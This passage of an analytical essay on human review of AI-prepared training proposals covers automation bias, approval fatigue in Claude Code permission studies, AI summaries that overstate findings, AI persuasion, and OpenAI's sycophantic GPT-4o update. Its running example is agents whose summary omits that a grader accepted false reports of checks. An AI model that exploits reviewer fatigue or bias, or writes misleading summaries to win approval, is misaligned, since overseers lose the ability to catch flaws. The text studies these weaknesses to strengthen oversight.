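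That result assumes that the two systems have different goals, and that each can run any test it likes and build on the other's findings. Yachbes and Tardos describe work by Collina and colleagues on a person who talks to several AI agents, each misaligned in a different way. If the person's goals are close to some weighted average of the agents' goals, competition among the agents can serve the person about as well as a perfectly aligned agent would. Copies of one model are unlikely to meet this condition, because they are misaligned in the same way and averaging their goals doesn't bring the result any closer to the person's. If the company asked one copy of the model behind the flawed grader to defend the run and another to argue against it, both might accept the share of verified answers as the measure of success and argue only about whether 83% was high enough.

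## Automation bias in people who approve AI proposals

Unlike the reviewers in the economic models above, real reviewers sometimes draw the wrong conclusions from the evidence they have. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to side with a computer against other evidence, which psychologists have studied since the 1990s. Sharkey rejected human approval of a single target because of this bias.

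### Errors of commission and omission

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that audit software, defines two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People commit an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice from an automated aid, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. For example, a pilot commits an error of commission by shutting down a healthy engine because of a false alert, and an error of omission by overlooking a failing engine when no alert sounds.

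A person can make both kinds of error in approving a single training proposal. In the grader example, the head of research followed a wrong recommendation to go ahead and missed the false reports that the summary left out. A general reluctance to trust the agents might have led her to refuse the run, but she could only have found the false reports by looking outside the summary.

A mistaken approval is due to automation bias only if better evidence was available to the approver. If the company had deleted the transcripts, her mistake would have come from a lack of information. If she had read them and failed to recognize a false report, it would have come from a lack of expertise.

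Automation bias also differs from complacency, in which someone stops monitoring a system because they assume it works. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies of both from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they traced both to how people divide their attention. They also found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot else to think about.

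Relying on a machine is often justified. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor, and programmers are right to run those instructions without reading them because compilers very rarely make mistakes. Trust is *calibrated* if it matches how reliable the machine is. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse, often because of false alarms. Even a reviewer with calibrated trust will sometimes approve a flawed proposal, so one bad approval doesn't establish a bias. To test for bias, researchers usually plant errors in the machine's output and count how many people follow them.

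### Experiments with pilots and physicians

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People without it monitored the instruments better, because those with it missed events that it failed to announce. Those with the computer also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and instruments that were always correct.

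In another early study, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so. The same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle. Reviewers' own accounts of how they would handle a bad proposal are therefore poor evidence of how they will act.

Macnamara (2026) points out that these early aids followed fixed rules and always gave the same output for the same input. AI systems adapt to new inputs, and many imitate expert judgement, so people may be even more susceptible to automation bias when using them.

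Papers on automation bias often report that wrong advice from a clinical computer program raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Ethical Psychology (2026) takes this figure from Kate Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review of 74 studies. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, instead credits a 2017 review and describes the medical research behind the figure as limited. The figure predates language models. The increase is relative, so a doctor who would otherwise be wrong in 20% of cases would be wrong in about 25%.

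*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to look at the AI's advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

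*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's top choice was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Half of the second group's cases came with good advice, so the effect in the cases with errors was probably larger than these averages.

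The trial was small and had no group without AI. Wrong advice misled some physicians, which is automation bias, but others may have scored lower only because they did not get the correct advice that the comparison group received. The result still shows that 20 hours of training did not make the physicians immune to planted errors.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of a remedy, in which 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a coloured traffic light calculated from the ratings of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians evidently knew enough to do better, so attention was probably part of the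 problem. Some of them may just have trusted the three models instead of ChatGPT, which works as long as those models don't make the same mistakes.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming a view, and that explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect on physicians. A head of research reviewing a training proposal nearly always sees the recommendation first, because that is what the agents send her.

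### How strong the bias is

Some experiments find much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared military cadets with 1,592 members of the public, who could change their answers after a computer made a recommendation. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials. In both samples, people were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion.

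The experiment tested only errors of commission, and it counted people as biased only if they switched to the computer's wrong answer. A reviewer reading a proposal usually has no earlier answer to switch from. The 9% figure may therefore be too low for approvals, but it is a reason not to assume that people believe whatever a computer tells them.

Low stakes may inflate the bias in other studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. A few studies found the bias in experts on realistic tasks, but it was much weaker.

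Paying people to be right may not be enough to prevent automation bias, though. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments with 3,132 participants, which Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released in July 2026. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. When an AI gave them deliberately wrong hints, they chose that option much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

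The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions. A percentage measured in a hospital or a cockpit therefore won't apply to a research lab, and a company that wants to know how strong the bias is among its reviewers has to test them.

### Analysts who followed a coin toss

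In October 2026, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic published an experiment on work much closer to AI research. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes it in detail. Fifty analysts experienced in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) used the programming agent Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farmers' cooperative. They had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options, such as whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost.

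For each choice, the agent was randomly assigned an option to favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent argued for its option but was not allowed to misrepresent the data, and it had to concede if the evidence went against it. Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The rate ranged from 81% to 92% across the four choices, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

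A little algebra turns the 86% into a measure of influence. Let $p$ be the chance that an analyst picks an option when the agent favours it, and $q$ the chance when the agent favours the alternative. If the agent favours each option equally often, the rate of agreement is

$$\frac{p+(1-q)}{2}=0.86,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p-q=0.72.$$

Reversing the coin toss would therefore have reversed the analyst's choice about 72% of the time. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued its case changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed.

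Few of them seem to have noticed. Afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said the arguments came from the agent. In the final questionnaire, 52% said the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. So a reviewer's sincere statement that she made up her own mind is weak evidence that she did.

This was not automation bias in the strict sense, because both options were defensible and nobody who followed the agent made an error. TecnoAndroid reasonably objects that accepting a sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's independence. The researchers had also made the agents' preferences stronger than they would normally be. But many choices in AI development are also between defensible options. For example, a grader can reasonably be judged by its agreement with human raters or by the share of verified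 answers, and the agents' preference between these measures can shape the next model without anyone making a mistake.

The agents had less influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. This effect was not significant at the usual level in the main statistical model ($p=0.069$, one-sided). By then the analysts had numerical results and a threshold to compare them with, so the agent had less room to persuade them. However, the agent's earlier arguments may have affected those results.

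Three of the 50 analysts who worked with an agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without one. The analysts without an agent were also slower, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. They had less experience on average, so the comparison can't show that the agent prevented errors, but it gives no reason to think that the analysts who used one would have done better alone.

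### The study of 1,053 command approvals

Anthropic has also tested how well people approve an AI system's actions. In Claude Code's manual mode, a prompt lets the user approve or refuse a command or file change before it happens. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default instead for most individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the reasons, including the results of a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers.

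A research vendor recruited the testers, all professionals, for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

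Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The automated check, which is itself an AI model, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the check allowed. It follows that both the tester and the check stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
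|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the check could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but testers seem to have been worse at spotting the commands that the check missed. A person who reviews after an automated check may therefore add less than their overall detection rate suggests. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

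Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it did not, part of the decline may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. The decline still fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

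In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They also avoid many prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

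The difference between 3% and 39% suggests that the same people can be much more critical when reviewing a whole plan. A plan describes what the user will get, whereas a command is a technical step towards it, and most commands are harmless. Training proposals resemble plans more than commands, which is encouraging. But users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want something simpler, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would catch.

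The study has several weaknesses as evidence about reviewers in general. The testers worked on artificial projects that no one needed, and they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. They may also have expected the vendor to have made the environment safe, in which case approving everything was a sensible way to finish. Programmers who work on their own code presumably look more carefully, though there are signs that they miss things too. Anthropic used an AI model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is only suggestive, because the users had chosen their own settings and the sessions were not a random sample.

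Anthropic was also promoting a product. People who use the automated check produce more code with Claude, and the company chose the task, the testers and the measure of success. This matters more for the 89% than for the 13.6%, because a developer can tune a check to the kinds of command it expects. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It acknowledged that the check was arguably worse than the existing process for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

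Finally, approving a training run differs from approving a command. A head of research sees only a few proposals a month, can consult colleagues, and will have to explain a failure, which should make her more careful than the testers. However, the dangerous commands were visible on the testers' screens, while the evidence of the flaw in the grader example was in transcripts that the head of research would have had to request. The study can't show which difference matters more, so 13.6% is not an estimate of the detection rate for training decisions. The study does refute the assumption that asking professionals for permission is enough to make them notice an obvious danger.

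### Approval rates and detection rates

Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users click through without reading. The experiment supports this, but the approval rate alone does not. Suppose that 3% of proposals are flawed. A perfect reviewer refuses exactly those and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 3% of proposals at random also approves 97%. For 1,000 proposals, 30 of them flawed, the results might look like this:

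| | Approval rate | Flawed proposals refused | Sound proposals refused | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 97% | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Mediocre reviewer | 97% | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| Refuses at random | 97% | 0.9 on average | 29.1 on average | 3% |

More generally, let $b$ be the share of proposals that are flawed, $d$ the detection rate, and $f$ the share of sound proposals that the reviewer refuses. The approval rate is

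$$A = 1 - bd - (1-b)f.$$

A company can easily measure the approval rate $A$, but this gives it only one equation with three unknowns. If it can separately estimate $b$, the share of proposals that are flawed, it can put an upper limit on the detection rate $d$. A reviewer cannot catch more flawed proposals than they refuse, so $d$ is at most $(1-A)/b$. For example, if 10% of proposals were flawed, a reviewer who approved 97% of all proposals caught at most 30% of the flawed ones. If $b$ is 3% or lower, a 97% approval rate is consistent with any detection rate.

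Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands.

Agreement between doctors and AI raises the same difficulty. Campagner (2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. The decisions matched the AI's advice up to 81% of the time, but the appropriateness of the clinicians' reliance varied, because someone can agree with an AI when it is wrong and disagree when it is right.

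A company that worries about rubber-stamping should therefore not set its reviewers a quota of refusals. They could meet it by refusing sound proposals, which would lower the approval rate without raising the detection rate, $d$. Anthropic could measure $d$ in the study of 1,053 testers because it had planted the dangerous commands. Pistillo and colleagues similarly suggest planting flawed proposals.

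### When deferring is rational

Many people would object that a reviewer who follows a system that is nearly always right isn't biased. She is using the best evidence she has, and overruling the system would usually make things worse. Medical research gives this objection some support. Medical Economics reports that where AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to check its work significantly lowered performance. It also reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. Part of the reason is algorithm aversion, which is strongest among highly trained experts.

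The objection is correct under certain conditions, which an example helps identify. Suppose that 1% of the proposals that agents recommend are flawed, and that a reviewer who reads each one suspects 80% of the flawed proposals and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, she suspects eight of the ten flawed ones and 198 of the 990 sound ones, so only 3.9% of her suspicions ($8/206$) are correct.

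The reviewer makes ten mistakes if she approves every proposal, but 200 if she refuses whenever she is suspicious, because she then approves two flawed proposals and refuses 198 sound ones. A company that judged her by the number of mistakes would tell her to defer to the AI.

The decision should depend on costs instead. Refusing on suspicion prevents eight flawed runs but causes 198 mistaken refusals, so it is worthwhile if a flawed run costs more than about 25 times as much as a mistaken refusal ($198/8$). If a mistaken refusal costs 90,000 dollars in idle chips, the reviewer should defer unless a flawed run would cost more than about 2.2 million dollars. Deferring is therefore sensible for a small experiment that the team can repeat next week. But a flaw in a frontier model that reaches millions of users would cost more than 2.2 million dollars, so she should stop the run even though her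 suspicion is probably wrong.

She can also investigate a suspicion before approving or refusing the proposal. Suppose a researcher can settle whether a proposal is flawed in one day, at a cost of 2,000 dollars. Investigating all 206 proposals she suspects would cost 412,000 dollars and catch eight flawed runs, at 51,500 dollars each. The option to investigate makes the case for deferring to the agents much weaker, because cheap checks let her act on a suspicion without trusting her own judgement over theirs.

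All this assumes she knows that 1% of proposals are flawed, which is hard to learn when flaws are rare. Even a hundred proposals in a row may well contain no flaws, as in the hard case above, and she may never hear about the flaws that do occur. Her experience would be much the same if one proposal in a thousand were flawed, though the expected benefit of checking would be a tenth as large. A long run of good results also tends to make people less attentive, which researchers call learned carelessness.

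Correlated errors weaken the objection further. Suppose agents prepare 100 graders, each with a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the company should expect one bad grader, and the other 99 may help expose it. But if all 100 come from the same model with the same blind spot, there might be a 99% chance that none is flawed and a 1% chance that all are. The expected number of flawed graders is one in both cases. If the damage grows with the square of that number, because flawed graders hide each other's effects and leave no sound graders to rely on, the expected damage is about 50 times greater when the errors are perfectly correlated.

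A reviewer who considers each grader separately will underestimate the value of a check when graders share flaws. Suppose each of 100 graders has a 1% chance of being flawed, a flawed grader costs 100,000 dollars, and a check costs 2,000 dollars and finds 80% of flaws. If the errors are independent, checking one grader saves 800 dollars on average ($0.01 \times 0.8 \times 100{,}000$), so she would rationally skip all 100 checks. If any flaw would be shared by all the graders, a single check can reveal it in the whole batch and saves 80,000 dollars on average, even if the damage grows only in proportion to the number of graders. She could then reasonably approve 99 of them unread, provided that she examines one properly and would stop the whole batch if it were flawed.

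## Reliance on AI-written summaries and recommendations

A reviewer has to read more than the preparer's description to examine even one grader properly. But she often reads only the description, because the full record is long and the summary is already in front of her. In the grader example, every number in the two-page summary was correct, but the summary still gave the head of research a wrong idea of the run.

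The most serious fact the agents left out was that a quarter of the pilot's transcripts reported checks that never took place. She could hardly have noticed that this was missing unless she already knew it. Playing down a fact can mislead a reader almost as much as leaving it out. If the agents had instead written, under "minor limitations" on the second page, that the grader reads only final answers, she would have had the essential fact, but having just looked at a rising chart, she would probably have taken it for a technicality.

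Agents can also overgeneralise. Over two days on the pilot's tasks, the grader marked more answers as verified. An agent that summarises this as "The new grader makes the model check its work" extends the result to other tasks and a three-week run, and assumes that the model really checked the answers the grader marked as verified.

The 83% figure is also less precise than it looks. If the pilot covered 2,000 answers, the usual 95% interval runs from 81% to 85%, but this accounts only for sampling error. If all the false reports are among the answers marked as verified, only about 58% of answers had a real check ($83-25$), which is no better than at the start of the pilot. A larger pilot would narrow the interval around 83% without moving it closer to 58%.

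Finally, the agents chose which options to present to the head of research. They offered the full run and, by implication, the old grader. They did not mention a grader that also reads the model's steps, or a three-day run followed by a comparison of answers with transcripts. She could have asked for either, but only if she thought of it herself.

An AI preparer might mislead a reviewer on purpose, but all of these losses can happen without intent. Researchers have measured some of them in models asked only to summarize.

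### How much AI summaries overstate

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. The study looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the quantity or group that a finding applied to, moving the finding from the past tense to the present, and turning it into a recommendation. In the grader example, "the share of answers marked as verified rose in the pilot" could become "the grader improves checking" and then "the company should adopt the grader".

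Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. Such conclusions were much more common in AI models' summaries of the same abstracts, and most models did worse when prompted not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Generalised conclusions, plain request | Generalised conclusions, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
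| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether summaries broaden conclusions simply because any summary has to simplify. They took 100 full medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high for the three models in this comparison as for the experts.

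The study measured departures from the original text, not errors of fact. Some of the original wording may have been too cautious, and putting a result in the present tense is often harmless. But a reviewer who asks for a summary of a pilot wants to know how broadly its results apply, and the models tended to remove that information.

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is partly responsible, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated broad scientific claims more highly than laypeople or experts did, and that ChatGPT-5 preferred such wording for reporting science, while the human respondents disliked it. Models may therefore also drop qualifications because they rate broad claims as more credible than experts do.

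All ten models in the 2025 study were out of date by late 2026. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested newer models on a related task, writing long research reports from many sources. They use *smoothing* to mean stating a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for limits and contradictions. An AI judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or more counted as materially overstated, and 4 or more as severely overstated. The results for one of the four sets of questions were as follows.

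| System | Materially overstated | Of which severely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

These percentages may be too high, because in a check of 73 conclusions, a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts of material overstatement. Claude models stayed closest to the original texts in the 2025 study, but here they overstated about twice as often as OpenAI's. The tasks differ, so the Claude models may not have got worse. But a company can't assume that a model that has done well on one kind of summary will do well on another.

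The agents overstated their conclusions partly because they hadn't read most of their sources. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search excerpts. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the agents the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either measure alone did much less. Telling agents to be careful therefore helps mainly when they also have the evidence. In the grader example, the agent that wrote the summary may never have opened a transcript.

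AI agents that divide a project often work from one another's summaries, which probably makes them more likely to miss caveats. For example, if each agent in a chain keeps a particular caveat 80% of the time, the chance that it remains after three summaries is about 51% ($0.8^3$). *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study covered one model and one publisher.

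Overstatement also depends on the question. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when someone asked which of two approaches was more promising and why, since the question presupposes a winner. A reviewer who asks "Which grader is better?" invites the same kind of answer. Another recurring fault was combining separately established findings into a conclusion that nobody had tested. For example, agents might test a grader, a dataset and a longer run one at a time, then report that the three together will improve the model.

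Newer models do better on narrower tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts overall at extracting and appraising evidence from single biomedical papers, and that the larger models rarely invented statements. The models still needed to improve at criticising methods and spotting contradictions. A reviewer needs help with these tasks because the flaw in the grader is methodological.

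### Emphasis and the reader's choice

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) studied changes of emphasis in summaries of 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Averaged over four models, the summary had a different sentiment from the original in 21.86% of cases and leaned noticeably towards the beginning of the text in 5.94%. Most of the sentiment changes were to or from neutral, and complete reversals were rare. The models were old and mostly small, so the rates are weak evidence about the agents that prepare training runs in late 2026.

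Alessa and colleagues measured only the texts and assumed, based on earlier psychological research, that a change of framing would influence readers. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) measured the choices of students, who could open cards with further information before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. Among decisions made after opening at most one card, how often students chose the safe option differed by 19 percentage points depending on whether the outcomes were worded as gains or losses. There was no clear difference among decisions made after opening more cards.

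Reading more may protect people from the effect of wording, but the students chose how many cards to open, and those who opened several may have been more careful to begin with. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a reviewer who opened a few transcripts would be unaffected by whether a summary reads "83% of answers are verified" or "17% of answers remain unverified".

If a company asks a second AI model to check a summary and gives it nothing else to read, the wording might sway that model too. In the same experiment, two of the six models still showed gaps of 28 to 66 points between the gain and loss versions even when they could open the cards.

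### Explanations and stated confidence

Reviewers can request reasons and a confidence estimate from the AI system that prepared a summary or recommendation. Whether this helps depends on what they can do with the answer.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school entrance exam questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports a more encouraging result from maze tasks. People relied less on the AI's wrong answers when its explanations made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze.

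These findings are consistent with each other if explanations help by making answers easier to check. A reader can trace a marked route through a maze to check it, while a plausible paragraph about a law question mostly makes the AI seem competent. The explanation "The share rose because the grader rewards answers that show a check" is similar to the law paragraph. It is true and would reassure most readers, but it doesn't help them verify that the checks happened. If the explanation set three answers next to the steps that produced them, the head of research could verify this within minutes.

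Stating an AI system's uncertainty can also help. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, though they still followed some of its wrong answers.

However, a preparer's confidence is useful to the reviewer only if it is lower for flawed proposals than for sound ones. Suppose ten of a hundred proposals are flawed and the agents report 90% confidence in each. They are perfectly calibrated, since 90 are sound, but their confidence can't help anyone find the ten flawed ones. The agents in the grader example did not suspect the flaw and would presumably have reported high confidence. The traffic light that improved physicians' diagnoses in the trial described earlier had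 an advantage here, because its rating came from three other models.

### Discussing a proposal with its preparer

A reviewer who doubts a summary may question the agents that wrote it. She may learn something, but she also gives very capable advocates a chance to persuade her.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The AI moved ratings 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In the fourth, the AI and canvassers both raised more money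 for a charity than a neutral conversation did, and the AI's increase was more than three times the canvassers'.

The researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information, and its advantage seems to have come from the quantity it provided. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were bad at noticing inaccurate claims, and the share of these claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

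A preparer can win a reviewer over by producing more arguments than she has time to assess, without lying or choosing a lenient test as in the persuasion model. The feeling of having learned a lot is a poor guide to accuracy, because inaccurate claims gave participants that feeling as strongly as accurate ones. A reviewer could reasonably ask for short answers and settle one factual point before going on to the next. But the slowed-down AI was still about as persuasive as the best-prepared debaters, so brevity alone won't remove its influence.

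The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI companies. The participants were online volunteers, not engineers, the subject was public policy, and nobody would have to answer for a wrong opinion. We also can't infer from a shift of a few points on a 100-point scale how many refusals would turn into approvals. Expertise might give a reviewer some protection, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, whereas a company could instruct its preparers to list the objections to their own proposals.

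The experiment in which analysts followed their agent's randomly assigned preference 86% of the time is closer to a reviewer's situation and supports the same conclusion. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically after ten months, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This later decline offers little protection to a reviewer who signs the same afternoon.

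### OpenAI's update of GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of a training decision in which it gave good metrics more weight than people's misgivings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Singha Roy and colleagues describe a similar fault, in which separate findings support a conclusion about a combination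 that nobody has examined closely enough.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good overall, and a small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the test results and the expert testers' impressions, and it launched the model. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

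The favourable picture came from metrics that people had designed and from users' ratings. Neither account mentions an AI system that summarised the evidence or recommended the launch, so the case is not evidence of how often AI-written summaries mislead reviewers. It does show that people can approve a harmful training objective based on evidence that looks favourable, even when no AI system prepared that evidence.

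The evidence had the same weakness as the pilot in the grader example. OpenAI had begun to train the model on thumbs-up ratings and also used those ratings as one of the measures in its A/B tests. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing. OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, a criticism that applies equally to the training objective and the tests.

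Unlike the head of research, the people who decided on the launch had independent evidence, but they gave it less weight because it was vague. That was not obviously unreasonable at the time, since testers may well have had similar feelings about updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI doesn't report how often this happened. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and committed to blocking future launches on qualitative signs alone if necessary, even when A/B tests look good. An AI-written summary would make that commitment harder to keep if it left out a comment like "slightly off" or reduced it to half a sentence below a table of good results.

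### The case for relying on summaries

The head of research can't read all the evidence behind every proposal. If the grader pilot produced 2,000 transcripts and comparing each with its answer takes fifteen minutes, reading them all would take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, concede that critics of machine summaries, themselves included, often compare the summaries with what an expert would have written, when the real alternative is usually to read nothing. Compared with reading nothing, even a summary that overstates a finding may leave the reader better informed.

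AI summaries can also be very good. In a study cited by Spitale and Germani, ten physicians judged summaries by the best adapted models equivalent to those of medical experts in 45% of cases and better in 36%. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists why many believe language models have largely solved summarisation: people tend to prefer their summaries to human ones, AI judges rate them higher, and they contain fewer invented statements. But results vary widely with the task. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites reported rates of invented content from 1.47% to 61.6%.

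Spitale and Germani offer a simple model of when a summary is worth reading. If $L$ is its length, its value is

$$V(L)=\frac{R(L)\,U(L)}{C(L)},$$

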